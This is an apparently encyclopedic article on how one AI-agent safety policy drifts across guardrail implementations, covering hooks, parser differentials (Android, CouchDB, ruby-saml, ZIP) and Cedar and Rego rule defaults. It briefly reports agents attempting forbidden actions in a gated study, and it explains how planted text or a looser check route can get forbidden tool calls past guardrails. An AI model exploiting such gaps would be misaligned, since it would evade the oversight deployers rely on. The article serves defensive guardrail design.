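# Semantic drift between guardrail implementations across programming languages and runtimes

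## How one safety policy comes to have several implementations

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running shell commands, editing files, sending email or querying a database. People who deploy agents usually want to limit these actions, so they write a *policy*, a set of rules for which requests to allow, deny or send to a person. A *guardrail* is software outside the model that applies the policy to each action before the agent takes it. Often several programs share this work. A Python library may enforce the policy in one service and a TypeScript library in another, while a short script enforces it for the coding agent on each developer's laptop. Each of these programs is an *implementation* of the policy. *Semantic drift* is a difference in meaning between implementations of one policy, which causes one to refuse a request that another allows. The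 difference may exist from the start or develop as the programs change.

A guardrail differs from written instructions to the model, though teams often rely on both. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing agent policies in the operating system, notes that many projects keep their rules in a plain-language file that the agent reads. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested the effect of such a file by having four coding agents work through small programming tasks with and without the same 278-word rules file. Two of its rules conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the rule that favored the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the other rule, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent.

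Dhuri also put a gate, a filter with no model in it, in front of a mock web service. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden action in only 5 of 90 gated steps, and all five attempts came from one agent, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents try.

### The path of one tool call

When a coding agent needs to delete an old build directory, the model cannot do it directly. It produces a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name (here the shell) and its arguments (the command text). The surrounding program then has to act on the call. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines it as everything in an agent except the model. It is also commonly called the runtime.

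Before executing the command, the runtime emits an event. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can register a *hook*, a handler that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's filter, then compares the command with a second filter if there is one. If the filters match, the hook's script receives the tool input as structured data, inspects the command and prints a decision. If the decision is to deny, Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If either filter fails to match, the script does not run. If the script runs but prints nothing, the call is not approved and moves on to the ordinary permission checks.

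In that set-up one script does nearly everything, but larger systems divide the work. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that serves both Claude Code and Codex. An *adapter* translates each runtime's own event into a common form with fields for the runtime, the phase, the tool's name and its input. The *policy engine* takes this request and returns a decision; CATP's engine checks a list of rules in order and stops at the first match. CATP logs the decision before returning it. The decision then takes effect at the *enforcement point*, the place in the running program where the command either runs or does not. This split is older than agents. NIST, the US standards institute, also defines separate components for computing and enforcing access decisions.

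This protection depends on the runtime delivering the event and enforcing a denial, both of which Zhou lists as assumptions. The check can also break, for example because the event is malformed or the disk is full. A check that *fails closed* denies the call when this happens. CATP fails closed once it has found a policy. If it finds none, the hook stays inactive and the call proceeds.

How much a guardrail can stop depends on where it attaches. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) rates the ability to intercept as strong for code inside the runtime or a hook just before execution, moderate for a gateway at a network boundary, and weak for an observer that receives a record after the fact. Two copies of one engine with identical rules can therefore give unequal protection if they attach at different points.

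### Why the copies multiply

In June 2026 Microsoft published an account of how its customers were controlling their agents. Every team had spread its rules across some mix of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), application code, classifiers that scan text for problems, and the extension points of agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents). The extension points come closest to what a security team needs, but each framework has its own. OpenAI's Agents SDK has input and output guardrails, Semantic Kernel has filters, and LangChain has callback handlers. As a result, Microsoft wrote, "the same policy has to be rewritten for every framework", and the security team has no single place to write or audit it.

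Teams that use the same policy engine and the same rules can still end up with different guardrails, because each team writes its own code to connect the engine to its agent. Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two mature general-purpose engines, deterministically decide whether a user may perform a given action on a given resource. Microsoft argues that neither engine models an agent's loop. The connecting code still has to determine when to call the engine, collect the facts it needs and enforce its decision in the host program.

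Microsoft has an interest in this account of the problem because it is promoting a remedy, the Agent Control Specification, but other sources support its description. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a practitioners' guide, sets up a hook against one kind of destructive shell command for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The configuration files look much alike, but the products differ in their event names, input fields and decision formats. The guide concludes that a project would have to maintain separate implementations and coordinate them by hand. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for mobile-network research, similarly calls hooks the least portable of its three building blocks (agents, skills and hooks), because both the available events and the contract for blocking an action vary by runtime.

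Using several programming languages also leads to multiple implementations of a policy. A company with services in Python and Go needs a guardrail that it can call from both, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) describes a toolkit with packages in five languages. Sometimes developers translate a whole agent into another language. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes the translation of a production coding agent from Rust to Python, including the engine that checks commands against rules. As long as the Rust version is still in use, there are two implementations of that engine.

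Then there are the agent products themselves, several of which may sit on one laptop. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven and found a wide spread of permission systems:

- Codex takes rules in Starlark, a small configuration language, with the outcomes allow, prompt and forbidden.
- Gemini CLI has four approval modes, from read-only planning to automatic approval of everything, plus a separate policy file for its sandbox.
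- OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder by default.
- Pi runs its built-in tools without any check and leaves permissions to extensions.

A company rule about production passwords would need a separate version for each of these, and for Pi somebody would first have to install or write the enforcer.

Some duplication is deliberate. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, places checks at both ends of the connection. Its first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), requires the server that provides a tool to validate inputs and control access. It also recommends that the client, on the agent's side, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), still recommends keeping a human in the loop. Different people often write the client and the server, so two independent implementations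 judge whether the same call is acceptable.

### The disagreement set

Let x be a request, and let f(x) and g(x) be the decisions of two implementations: allow, deny or escalate to a person. The *disagreement set* contains every request on which they differ:

D(f, g) = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) }

Only part of D is dangerous. Let p(x) be the decision that the policy calls for on request x. The unsafe part of D consists of the requests that f or g allows when p(x) is deny. If p(x) is allow and one implementation denies the request, somebody loses time and perhaps files a complaint, but nothing forbidden happens. Requests that should go to a person but run without one also belong in the unsafe part, though they are less serious.

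When a hook answers "ask", the result can be a question to the user, a refusal or a tool call that goes ahead, depending on the runtime. Suppose a policy requires a person to review every change to a production database, and a hook answers "ask" when such a change is attempted. In the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot agent, the user normally gets a prompt. In Copilot's cloud version nobody is there to answer, so "ask" counts as "deny", according to GitHub's documentation, which is inconvenient but safe. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the Codex documentation as it stood in May 2026, lists "ask" among the answers that Codex can parse but does not yet support. Codex marks the hook as failed, reports an error and continues the tool call.

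D leaves out mistakes that f and g share. If both allow a forbidden request, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The harm from a disagreement depends on how the implementations are combined. When a call must pass both, as when a client and a server each check it, the stricter one blocks what the other wrongly allows. When an agent can do the same work by either of two routes, it can get a forbidden request through the one with the looser check. OpenAI describes its own hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

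### Accidents and attackers

Suppose that one request in a million, in ordinary traffic, falls in the unsafe part, and that agents make 10,000 calls a day by a route where the looser implementation decides. The expected number of accidents is

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 per day,

or about one in 100 days. (The chance of at least one accident in any given 100 days is about 63 percent.) If a typical accident does little damage, a company might reasonably live with that.

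An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from ordinary traffic. Agents read web pages, documents and code written by strangers, who can plant text there to steer the agent towards a particular call. Zhou's threat model goes further and lets the agent itself choose tool names and inputs, including malformed ones. An attacker needs only one input in the unsafe part, and can reuse it against the same target and anyone else who runs the same pair of programs. The risk therefore depends on how hard such an input is to find, not on the one-in-a-million figure. If the guardrail is open source, the attacker can search for one without sending the target any requests.

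Average agreement is a weak measure of security because it weights each request by how often people make it, so strange requests hardly count, even when two implementations agree on 99.9999 percent of traffic. That level of agreement is also hard to verify. If one request in a million caused an unsafe disagreement, a team that replayed a million randomly chosen requests from its logs through both programs would still find none about 37 percent of the time.

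### Changed settings and changed models

Two other problems look like semantic drift from the outside. Drift means that two implementations, f and g, make different decisions on the same request x with the same loaded rules R, so f(x, R) ≠ g(x, R).

If two machines apply different rules, the problem is configuration rather than drift. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an administrator's policy can reach a machine from several sources, and by default Claude Code applies the highest-ranked one and ignores the rest without a warning. Two laptops can therefore run the same program under different rules. OpenAI also lets administrators turn off Codex's hooks entirely. Such differences may do as much damage as drift, but delivering the right settings fixes them without changes to the engine. The distinction is sometimes unclear. GitHub's machine-wide policy hooks, which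 ordinary users cannot disable, work in the command-line Copilot but are not supported in the cloud version, so no setting can make them run there.

If the model changes, x changes. Dhuri's four agents wrote different code under the same rules file, and a new model version may likewise start making calls that the old one never made. The guardrails have stayed as they were. Still, a new model can push traffic into a disagreement set that had been sitting there unnoticed, and the incident will then look like the model's fault. (The distinction gets harder to draw when the guardrail is itself a language model, as with the approval reviewer that Barbaste and colleagues found in Codex.)

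### Where the meaning can diverge

Implementations of the same rules can still differ in three places. One is *reading*, the step that turns raw text into a command, a path or a web address. A *parser differential* occurs when two parsers interpret the same bytes differently. It is most dangerous between the guardrail and the program that carries out the request.

Another is *evaluating*, because two engines may apply the same list of rules to the same structured request in different ways. CATP's engine stops at the first matching rule, whereas Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode uses the last. If a broad "allow" is followed by a narrow "deny", CATP's engine allows a request that matches both rules, and OpenCode denies it.

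Implementations can also differ in *describing the action*. A policy engine can evaluate only what the runtime and the adapter pass to it, so a rule about file paths can't be applied to an event that has no path field. Zhou connected two runtimes to a single engine and log, and found that the runtimes' tool names and input fields still differed enough that sharing the pipeline "does not make policies portable".

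## When the checker and the program that acts read the same input differently

A guardrail usually receives a request as text, such as a line of shell or a document in JSON (a common format that stores data as named fields with values). Before the guardrail can apply a rule, a *parser* has to turn the text into a structure, for example a command and its arguments. The program that carries out the request needs a structure too, and it often has a parser of its own. If the two parsers disagree, a forbidden request can get through in five steps:

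1. The request arrives as a string of bytes.
2. The checker parses the bytes into a structure.
3. The checker applies the policy to this structure and approves it.
4. The checker passes on the original bytes, not the structure.
5. The second program parses the bytes again, gets a different structure and acts on that one.

Let b be the bytes, P₁ the checker's parser, P₂ the parser of the program that acts, and r the rule, which returns allow or deny. The guardrail computes r(P₁(b)), but the action that happens is P₂(b). The dangerous inputs are

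U = { b : r(P₁(b)) = allow and r(P₂(b)) = deny }

This is an unsafe disagreement between two implementations that share one rule and differ only in their parsers. A reviewer will find nothing wrong with the rule, and each parser may pass its own tests. Many disagreements between P₁ and P₂ are harmless because they affect only fields that the rule ignores.

Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) describes a problem the security firm has met several times in its audits. A proxy receives a user's request and checks with a separate authorization service whether the user may make it. The authorization service parses the request as an action open to ordinary users and approves it. The proxy uses a different parser, which reads the same bytes as an administrator's action, and forwards the request. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*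 (2026) reports the same weakness in AI agents. In Adversa AI's June 2026 survey, ten of the eleven agents had command filters that read text differently from the shell.

### Why two parsers disagree

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, traced 18 examples to their root causes. They chose examples whose causes they could establish from public information, so the survey shows what can go wrong but not how often each cause occurs.

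Some formats allow inputs with more than one valid reading. The JSON standard recommends unique field names within an object but does not require them, and it has no rule for choosing between duplicates. The ZIP archive format permits two files with the same name and doesn't specify which one to use. Sometimes the rules are clear but spread across several standards. To parse an email address, a programmer needs the standards for email, domain names and host names, and email parsers disagree on whether the part after the @ may contain an underscore.

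Repeated fields can cause trouble even when every developer has documented what their code does. If a parameter occurs twice in a web address, Go's standard library returns the first value, while Django, a Python web framework, returns the last. Neither has a bug, but a system that checks the request with one and acts on it with the other can be vulnerable, because it may act on a value it never checked.

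Parsers that accept malformed input have more room to differ, because a format's rules usually cover only valid input. In 2020 a security researcher showed this with XML, another text format, which marks up data with nested tags. Several XML parsers in Apple's iOS accepted the same invalid comment but placed its end at different points, so one parser skipped text that another treated as content. This mattered because iOS stores permissions in XML.

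Programs can also disagree at a lower level, about which characters a sequence of bytes represents. In 2022, the video-conferencing service Zoom had a flaw in which two XML parsers, one on the server and one in the recipient's app, both accepted a byte sequence that the encoding standard forbids. One parser read it as a single character and the other as three, so they found the tags in different places, and the recipient's app read one chat message as two.

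Any step that decodes, expands or tidies a request after the check can also turn it into something the checker did not approve. In a 2020 flaw in F5 Networks equipment, a front server used the web address to decide whether to forward a request. The server behind it then simplified the address by its own rules and arrived at a different path.

The last kind of disagreement is harder to see because both programs split the input into the same parts but interpret one part differently. GitLab, a platform for hosting code, had a Go proxy in front of a Ruby application. The proxy was supposed to rewrite one type of request before passing it on. The Ruby framework let a header override a request's type, but the proxy ignored that header. Comparing the two programs' parse trees (the nested structures that parsers build) would have shown no difference.

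Ali and Smith conclude that the usual textbook model is too narrow because it covers only valid inputs for which two parsers build different trees. In many real cases, the input is invalid and both parsers should have rejected it, or the developers had slightly different formats in mind from the start.

### Android, 2013

An Android app is a ZIP archive that its developer has signed. Before installing it, the phone checks the signature to make sure nobody has changed the contents. A verifier written in Java and an installer with a reader written in C both read the archive.

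The two readers stored their results differently, so when an archive contained two files with the same name, the Java code kept the last one and the C code returned the first, according to Ali and Smith's analysis. The phone therefore verified one file and installed the other, which let an attacker add code to a properly signed app without invalidating its signature. *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists Android versions 1.6 to 4.2 as affected.

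Android's patch, *Remove support for duplicate file entries*, changed only a few lines, making the Java reader stop with an error if a name occurs twice. *APK duplicate file* (2013), a record in a public database of Android flaws, credits the discovery to Jeff Forristal of Bluebox Security. It dates the patch to February 2013, more than four months before Bluebox's report in July.

Rejecting duplicates did not make the two readers equivalent. Ali and Smith describe a second flaw in the same pair, in which the Java verifier misread very large values in a length field and so looked for a file's contents in the wrong place. An archive exploiting this flaw needed no duplicate names. Android's engineers also changed the readers themselves. Root's *Reconcile differences between zip implementations* made the two behave alike. Kamath's *Unify zipfile implementations* moved one reader into a standalone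 library that refuses duplicates and compares the sizes in the archive's index with those stored beside each file.

Android 7.0 changed what the signature covers. Android's documentation explains that under the old scheme, the verifier had to process many untrusted data structures and then discard whatever the signature did not protect. The newer scheme signs the whole archive as one block of bytes, except the part that holds the signature. Two programs may still read an ambiguous archive differently, but an attacker can no longer make someone else's signed app ambiguous without breaking the signature. A malicious developer can still sign an ambiguous archive of their own.

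### CouchDB, 2017

CouchDB is a database that stores user accounts as JSON documents. A field called "roles" lists each user's privileges, and ordinary users may not give themselves any. CouchDB had two JSON parsers, one in JavaScript and one in Erlang, which most of the database is written in.

When a user document contained the `roles` field twice, Apache CouchDB used the second value to decide whether to accept the document and the first to decide what the new user could do (*CVE-2017-12635*, 2017). Someone without administrator rights could therefore create an administrator. Combined with another flaw, this gave access to shell commands on the server. The vulnerability affected all versions of CouchDB at the time.

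The maintainers changed the Erlang parser to pick the last value of a duplicate field, as the JavaScript parser already did. Documents with duplicate fields still worked, and according to the advisory, upgrades within a series should be seamless. But these ambiguous documents remain legal, so the same disagreement can return if someone later puts a program whose parser takes the first value in front of CouchDB.

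### ruby-saml, 2025

In the CouchDB and Android flaws, the check and the action were separate steps, but the ruby-saml flaws were inside the check itself. The ruby-saml library lets Ruby applications accept logins from a company's central identity service through the SAML standard. The identity service sends a signed XML document that names the user. This document passes through the user's browser, so the application has to verify that nobody altered it in transit.

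The signature covers a small block, which contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the statement naming the user. To verify the statement, the library must check that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the statement. If both match, the statement is genuine.

GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for different parts of signature verification. In some documents, the two parsers found different signature elements for the same query. The library then verified a genuine signature over a genuine block, but compared the statement identifying the user with an unsigned hash from elsewhere in the document. Both checks passed, so an attacker who held one valid signature from the organization, for example from an ordinary user's login, could log in as anyone.

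GitHub was testing the library for its own use and had invited outside researchers to attack it. One of them, ahacker1, reported a bypass on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, a GitHub researcher found a second one that also worked against the fixes planned for the first. After finding two parsers in the code, the researchers still had to work out whether a disagreement between them would help an attacker, find a real one, and build a working exploit around it. GitHub notes that a simple check for errors that Nokogiri recorded but did not raise would have stopped at least one exploit, though the parsers would still have disagreed.

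The maintainer ruled out the obvious repair, dropping one parser, because it would have broken existing applications. A compatible fix came out in version 1.18.0 in March 2025, four months after the first report. GitHub argues that the deeper problem was that the library didn't take the hash from the signed block, which it had already extracted. Doing so would have made it secure in this case even with two parsers.

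The fix for an older line of releases was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reported in December that versions up to 1.12.4 still had an authentication bypass caused by the same pair of parsers, but version 1.18.0 did not.

### How widespread the disagreements are

Single cases don't show whether such disagreements are rare. Trail of Bits compared the parsers that Go programmers commonly use for JSON, XML and YAML (a popular configuration format). The comparison also included the second version of Go's JSON parser, which was still a proposal in June 2025.

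| Input | JSON | JSON v2 (proposal) | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated field | Takes the last | Rejects | Takes the last | Rejects |
| Field name in the wrong case | Accepts | Does not match | Does not match | Does not match |
| Unknown field | Accepts, can be switched off | Accepts, can be switched off | Accepts | Accepts, can be switched off |
| Extra data before the document | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
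| Extra data after the document | Accepts when reading a stream | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Most JSON parsers take the last of two repeated fields. Trail of Bits cites a comparison by the security firm Bishop Fox in which only seven of 49 parsers took the first, and none of the seven was the most popular in its language. Ignoring case in field names, as Go's standard parser does, is much less common. Every other parser that Trail of Bits tested, including the defaults for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java, treats names that differ in case as different fields. Programmers cannot turn off Go's behavior, though people have complained about its security effects since at least 2016. A guardrail in Python and a tool in Go may therefore read the same input differently even when each uses its language's standard parser.

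Go's XML parser was lenient enough to extract data from a document in another format. In 2020 Google's Project Zero found that an attacker could make Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, receive a JSON reply where it expected XML. The parser read it anyway, and an attacker who controlled part of the reply's content could bypass authentication. Trail of Bits later built a single file from which three Go parsers each extracted a different action.

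These findings come from a company's audits and tests, which didn't count how many Go programs are exposed. A study of ZIP gives better numbers. Parsers can read the same ZIP archive differently because it stores some information twice. As heise's *Archive abysses* explains, a parser traditionally starts at the end of the file, finds a record that points to a central index, and follows the index to the individual files, each of which has its own header. If the index and a header conflict, the parser has to use one or the other.

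*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages. Its tool, ZipDiff, generates altered archives, has every parser extract them and compares the results. From the differences, the researchers identified 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new, and built sample archives for each type to test on every pair of parsers.

You et al. compared 50 parsers and found that 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 99.7 percent, disagreed on at least one type of ambiguity.

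The 99.7 percent figure means that somebody who wants two ZIP parsers to disagree will nearly always find a way to make them. The researchers built the samples to be ambiguous, so the figure does not apply to ordinary archives, which all 50 parsers should extract successfully. The researchers demonstrated practical attacks in five settings, including getting past email security filters, impersonating extensions for the VS Code editor, and altering signed Java archives without failing the signature check in the Spring Boot framework. Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a vulnerability identifier in response.

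Comparisons like these also miss errors that all parsers share. *VUPER* (2026), which presents a formally verified parser for a telecommunications format, found four kinds of departure from the standard in every existing parser it tested. Researchers have extended the comparisons to other formats, including Python's pickle format for stored objects (*PickleFuzzer*, 2026).

### The dispute over tolerance

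Many of these parsers are lenient on purpose. The robustness principle, also known as Postel's law, is the advice to "be conservative in what you send, be liberal in what you accept". Specifications have gaps and programmers make mistakes, so a network of programs that rejected every irregularity would break constantly. Tolerance also makes formats easier to extend. Android could introduce its new signatures without cutting off old phones because those phones ignored the extra data.

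Tolerating malformed input causes problems when two programs handle the same request, because each may repair it sensibly but in a different way. CrowdStrike's *Preventing Exploitation of the ZIP File Format* blames this principle of tolerance, together with ZIP's redundancy, for the wide variety of archives that are accepted but that different parsers read differently.

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Michael Locasto took the criticism further in 2013. They belong to a school called language-theoretic security, which treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language. A program should define that language exactly and check the whole input against it before acting. According to Ali and Smith, the four also wanted designers to keep formats simple enough to prove two parsers equivalent.

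"Simple" here has a technical meaning that depends on a format's grammar, the set of rules that generates all its valid strings. In a *context-free* grammar, each rule applies regardless of the surrounding text, which is enough to describe nested brackets or tags. No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same strings. Such an algorithm does exist for *deterministic* context-free grammars, roughly those whose strings a parser can read from left to right without guessing. Sassaman and colleagues proposed staying within this deterministic class.

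Ali and Smith point out that this asks a slightly wrong question. Two parsers can accept the same strings and still build different trees, and for security the trees matter. Surprisingly, the harder-sounding question is easier to answer: an algorithm can decide for any two context-free grammars whether they accept the same strings with the same trees. The trick is to replace every rule

A → w with A → [ w ]

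so that the brackets in each string record its tree. The bracketed grammars are always deterministic, and they generate the same strings exactly when the original grammars agree on both strings and trees.

It isn't clear how much the theory helps with existing software. Real parsers seldom follow a written grammar. Ali and Smith found checks scattered through the code that uses the data, and one parser that just ran a text-search command over its input. A proof about trees also would not have ruled out the GitLab flaw. The theory seems most useful for designing new formats, including one for guardrail requests.

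Thomson and Schinazi (2023) make this criticism from within the institutions that write internet standards. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an informational, non-binding document published by the Internet Architecture Board, they warn against applying the robustness principle too broadly. If programs quietly accept errors, the errors spread, and new programs eventually have to copy them to communicate at all. They recommend active maintenance instead, in which people notice unexpected input, report it, and correct the specification or the faulty program.

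That advice works only if someone can update the software at both ends. A company that writes both its guardrail and its tools can usually do this, so it has little reason to tolerate malformed requests between them. It has much less control over the shell, old archives or other people's websites. Strictness also does not guarantee agreement. Ali and Smith note that parsers with different criteria for rejection can still disagree about which inputs to accept.

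### What the remedies cost

*Strict rejection* means refusing any input that two parsers might read differently. It works well when people can list the ambiguities, as with Android's duplicate names. Its main drawback is reduced compatibility. A white paper on flaws in Python's archive handling (Alpha-Omega, 2025) describes how the need to open old files keeps old features and bugs in place. Adding strictness from outside an existing parser is also awkward. Trail of Bits wrote a stricter wrapper for Go's JSON parser that rejects unknown fields, names that differ only in case, and trailing data. The wrapper is significantly slower because it has to parse the input twice, and it still misses two fields with exactly the same name.

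A strict checker must accept only inputs that both parsers read the same way and refuse the rest, so it does not have to understand everything the second program accepts. A guardrail built this way will refuse some harmless inputs, which can annoy users enough that they turn it off.

Parsing the input only once prevents the checker and the program that acts from reading it differently. The checker passes on the structure it has approved, and the program never receives the original bytes. If the parser misreads a request, the program runs the same misread version that the checker approved, so the user may get the wrong result but not one that the policy forbids.

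A bug in Java's standard library shows how easily code can end up reading the same input twice. When a program listed the files in a ZIP archive, chose one and asked for its contents, the library looked the file up again by name. If two files shared that name, it could return the wrong one. Pai (2025) fixed this in *ZipFile::entries and ZipFile::getInputStream not consistent with each other* by having the library record the chosen file's position in the archive. ruby-saml would have avoided its bug in much the same way if it had taken the hash from the block it already had.

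Parsing the input only once is easy within one program but harder between separate programs. A Python guardrail cannot pass a Python object to a Go service, and many tools accept only text. Changing what a tool accepts may break its other callers, the same difficulty that kept the second XML parser in ruby-saml.

*Re-serializing* is the usual answer at such a boundary. The checker writes fresh text from the structure it approved and sends that instead of the original. Duplicate fields and stray data disappear, because the structure has no place for them. If S is the function that writes the text, the requirement is

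P₂(S(v)) = v for every approved structure v.

If the checker re-serializes the input it parsed, P₂ only has to read the checker's output correctly, rather than agree with P₁ on everything an attacker might send. That output is far less varied and far easier to test.

The writing step can go wrong too. Zoom's server parsed each message and wrote a new one, but it copied the invalid bytes into the new message, where the recipient's parser misread them. Ali and Smith describe another case in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It read two identifiers in a certificate as different but printed them the same way, so a program that relied on the printed version could confuse them. Re-serializing also takes time and can invalidate a signature over the original bytes. If the checker's structure has no place for a field that the tool needs, the field is lost.

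For shell commands, the parse-once approach is to start a program directly with a list of arguments instead of passing a line of text to the shell, so the shell has nothing to reinterpret. The agent loses pipes, loops and other shell features, and the guardrail must still account for what the program will do with its arguments. Some programs treat an argument as a command and parse it again.

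## When policy engines evaluate the same rule differently

The policy engines in two guardrails can load the same rules, receive the same structured request, and still return different decisions. A rule such as "nobody may read secret files" leaves open what happens if no rule matches a request, if two rules conflict, or if a file has no label. Designers of policy engines have handled these cases differently.

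A Cedar policy consists of statements that permit or forbid a *principal* (the user or agent making the request) to perform an action on a resource. Rego, the language used by Open Policy Agent (OPA), has no built-in notion of permitting or forbidding. The policy author defines named values, such as `allow`, and the conditions under which they hold, and the calling program decides what to do with them.

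### When no rule matches

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies every request that no permit statement covers. Let P be the set of permit statements that match a request and F the set of matching forbid statements. Then Cedar's decision is

allow if P is not empty and F is empty, otherwise deny.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, accepts a proposed change unless a policy rejects it, so the decision is "allow" whenever F is empty. Whenever P and F are both empty, this convention allows a request that Cedar would deny.

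*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes this difference in a prototype decision layer for AI agents, which Chernov tested first on a library of Kubernetes policies and then on Cedar's published examples. The prototype's "allow" rules had no effect because it allowed everything unless a rule denied it. A Cedar policy copied into the prototype would have allowed any request that its forbid statements didn't match. A reviewer comparing the two sets of rules line by line could easily have missed this, because the default isn't written in either set.

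In Rego, the policy author chooses the default. Without one, `allow` is *undefined* when no rule makes it true, so Open Policy Agent (OPA) returns no value for it. The outcome then depends on the calling code. A program that proceeds only when the answer is "true" will block the request, but one that stops only when the answer is "false" will let it through. For access control, OPA's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends adding the line `default allow := false`, which turns the undefined result into an ordinary denial.

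### When several rules match

In Cedar, one matching forbid statement overrides any number of permits, regardless of the order of the statements. Order matters in CATP's engine, which stops at the first match, and in OpenCode, which uses the last match.

Rego supports both ordered and unordered rules. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes an `else` keyword that chains rules together and stops at the first match. It suggests the keyword for porting rules from an order-sensitive system such as iptables, a Linux firewall, but advises using it sparingly. If two ordinary rules give the same name different values, OPA reports an error, which the calling program has to handle. In the documentation's example, a user called Bob is mistakenly on both a list of power users, who get 32 GB of memory, and a list of restricted users, who get 4 GB, so OPA returns an error instead of a memory limit.

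Suppose a team moves a list of rules from an engine where any matching forbid overrides every permit to one that applies the first matching rule. Both engines deny by default. The only decisions that change are for requests that match a permit first and a forbid later, which the old engine denied and the new one allows.

Moving rules from an engine that uses first match to one where forbid always wins is safer than the reverse, but it can break legitimate work. For example, a list might first allow the release bot to publish software and then forbid everyone to publish. The bot can publish under first match, but nobody can if forbid always wins, so the team has to rewrite the second rule to exclude the bot.

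### A file without a label

Missing information causes subtler disagreements. Take a policy under which anyone may read any file except those labelled secret. In Cedar it looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);
forbid (principal, action, resource)
  when { resource.label == "secret" };
```

There are at least two natural ways to write it in Rego. One defines what is forbidden and allows the rest:

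```
default allow := false
allow if not forbidden
forbidden if input.resource.label == "secret"
```

The other puts the condition directly into the permit:

```
default allow := false
allow if input.resource.label != "secret"
```

All three versions give the same answer for a labelled file. Now an agent asks to read an unlabelled one.

| Engine | What happens to the rule about secret files | Decision |
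|---|---|---|
| Skips a rule that errors (Cedar) | The missing label causes an error, so the engine ignores the rule | Allow |
| Treats a missing field as no match | The rule does not apply | Allow |
| Denies on any error | The missing label causes an error, which ends the evaluation | Deny |
| Rego, separate `forbidden` rule | `forbidden` is undefined, so `not forbidden` holds | Allow |
| Rego, condition inside the permit | The comparison is undefined, so `allow` keeps its default value, false | Deny |

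The two Rego versions differ because any comparison with an undefined value, including "not equal", is itself undefined. An undefined condition inside the permit makes the permit fail, but in the version with a separate rule, `not` turns the undefined value into a success. The same engine can therefore return opposite decisions for two translations of the same English sentence.

Ignoring a permit, as Cedar does, is cautious because it can only shrink P, which may turn an "allow" into a "deny". Cedar's handling of prohibitions is incautious, since ignoring one can only shrink F and may turn a "deny" into an "allow". How much this matters depends on how broad the permits are. If each permit covers a narrow case, a request with missing data will often match none of them and be denied anyway. Guardrails for coding agents tend to have broad permits and a short list of prohibitions, so an ignored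 prohibition is probably the more serious problem for them.

Denying a request whenever any rule hits an error avoids this, but one faulty rule can then block unrelated requests. If a rule about file labels fails on every request that has no file, the agent can no longer send email.

Guardrails written in general-purpose programming languages also differ. In JavaScript, a missing label reads as `undefined`, which does not equal "secret", so the prohibition does not apply. In Python, the usual dictionary lookup raises an error, so the decision depends on the error handling. Rephrasing the rule can also change the result. If the policy forbids every file that is not labelled public, a JavaScript guardrail will block the unlabelled file, but Cedar will still skip the rule and allow it.

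### Catching the error in advance

Cedar's *validator* can find this mistake before any request arrives. The developer writes a schema that lists the types of users, actions and resources, their attributes, and whether each attribute is required or optional. The validator checks the policy against this schema, much as a typechecker checks a program. If the schema marks `label` as optional, the validator rejects the rule above because the rule reads `label` without first checking that it exists.

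The obvious repair is to add the check:

```
when { resource has label && resource.label == "secret" }
```

This version passes validation and never causes an error, but it still allows the unlabelled file. All the validator has done is force the author to think about the case. An author who wants to block unlabelled files has to write that into the rule:

```
unless { resource has label && resource.label != "secret" }
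```

The prohibition now applies to files labeled "secret" and to files with no label. Neither version depends on how an engine handles errors, so both are also easier to translate into another language.

A stricter option is to make the label a required attribute. The Cedar team presented the resulting guarantee in a 2023 conference talk, *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*: evaluation will not produce an error if the policies, the stored data and the request all fit the schema. The team proved this for a formal model of Cedar. If an adapter sends a file without its required label, the request doesn't fit the schema, so the rule can still fail at run time, and Cedar will still skip it. The program that builds the requests therefore has to check them against the schema as well.

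In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write access policies for open-source projects, including a bookstore that lets customers see premium offers after two years of membership. The schema made the length of membership optional, but a model's first draft compared it with two without checking that it existed. The validator rejected the draft, and the model used the error message to add the check. The rule was a permit, so an error at run time would only have hidden an offer from a customer.

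Many developers seem to skip the validator or ignore it. Mostofa and colleagues ran it on the Cedar policies in the 53 projects in their collection that used the language, and 2,167 of 3,890 statements failed. The projects were public, and some were small. The guarantee against errors does not cover the statements that failed, though a failed check does not show that a policy makes wrong decisions.

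### Errors inside a rule

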